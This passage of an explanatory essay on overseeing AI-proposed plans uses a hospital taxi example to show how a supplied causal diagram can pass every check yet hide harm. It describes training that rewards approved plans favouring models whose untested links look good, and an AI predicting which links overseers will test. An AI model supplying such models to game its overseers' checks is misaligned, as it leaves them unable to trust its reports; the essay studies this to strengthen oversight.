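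Experts could audit a model of text reminders, but they would struggle to audit a mechanism that none of them had seen before. Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could help such proposals, because people could extract a world model from a capable AI instead of building one. They leave practical extraction methods to future work. Overseers would also still have to audit the extracted model to judge whether it was good enough for the plan in question.

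Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for the safety of advanced AI includes informed oversight, in which the overseer knows whatever the AI knew when it chose an action. This would expose an AI that foresaw a harm and kept quiet about it. Google DeepMind concedes that it would miss harms the AI did not foresee. If the AI never worked out that patients would book slots on the appointment-swapping app just to trade them, it would have nothing to disclose.

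### Checking a supplied model

Suppose the hospital's AI proposes a free taxi for every patient and supplies a causal diagram. In the diagram, the offer of a taxi and distance from the hospital both affect whether patients have transport, and transport affects whether they attend. The diagram has no other arrows.

The manager can first check the diagram against existing records. If distance affects attendance only through transport, then among patients who have transport, those who live far away should attend as often as those who live nearby. A clear difference would show that the diagram is wrong or that something hidden affects both transport and attendance. Equal rates would support the diagram, but they would also fit others, including one that reverses both arrows, so that attendance causes transport and transport causes distance. That diagram is absurd here, but people might not notice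 a similar error in an unfamiliar subject.

She can also test a single link. For a week, the hospital could offer taxis to 20 randomly chosen patients a day and compare how often they and the other patients have transport. The test is cheap, and she can stop it at any time. She has to keep everything else the same. If staff also phone the patients who get the offer, the test will measure the combined effect of the taxis and the calls.

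Finally, she can hold back the results of something the hospital has already done, as economists did with the treated villages in Mexico, and ask the AI to predict them. For example, the hospital might have paid for 40 taxis a day during a bus strike. An accurate prediction is good evidence only if the AI has never seen those results. This may be hard to ensure when the AI manages the hospital's records, and the high scores on Asia show how misleading a remembered answer can be.

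### Two models that pass every check

Even if the supplied model passes all these checks, another model could pass them too. The second model is the same except that taxis begin to block the entrance once more than 60 arrive in a day, and each taxi after the 60th delays every ambulance by 0.2 minutes. The table shows how long an ambulance takes to get from the gate to the door under each model.

| | Taxis per day | Supplied model | Rival model |
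|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records | 10 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Test of one link | 20 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Bus strike | 40 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Full plan | 160 | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |

None of the checks involved more than 40 taxis a day, so they could not have distinguished the models. The rival model predicts that ambulances would take 9 minutes at 80 taxis a day. Even if the manager added taxis gradually, she would notice this only if somebody was timing the ambulances, and the supplied diagram gives her no reason to arrange that. A gradual start also offers no protection against sudden, irreversible harm.

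The problem gets worse if training rewards the AI for approved plans. The two models fit the manager's evidence equally well, but the one the AI supplied is more likely to get the plan approved. Such training would therefore favour models whose untested links make plans look good, even if the AI never sets out to deceive anyone. The AI's accuracy on the links the manager tests would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest, particularly if it can predict which links she will test.

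She could make this harder by choosing her tests at random after the AI has committed to a diagram. She could also reward a separate AI for finding a model that passes the same checks but predicts the worst outcome, much as Jalaldoust and colleagues search for the highest error that their data and diagram allow. In the taxi example, this search would show that the delay could reach at least 20 minutes, but only if somebody had included ambulances among the variables.
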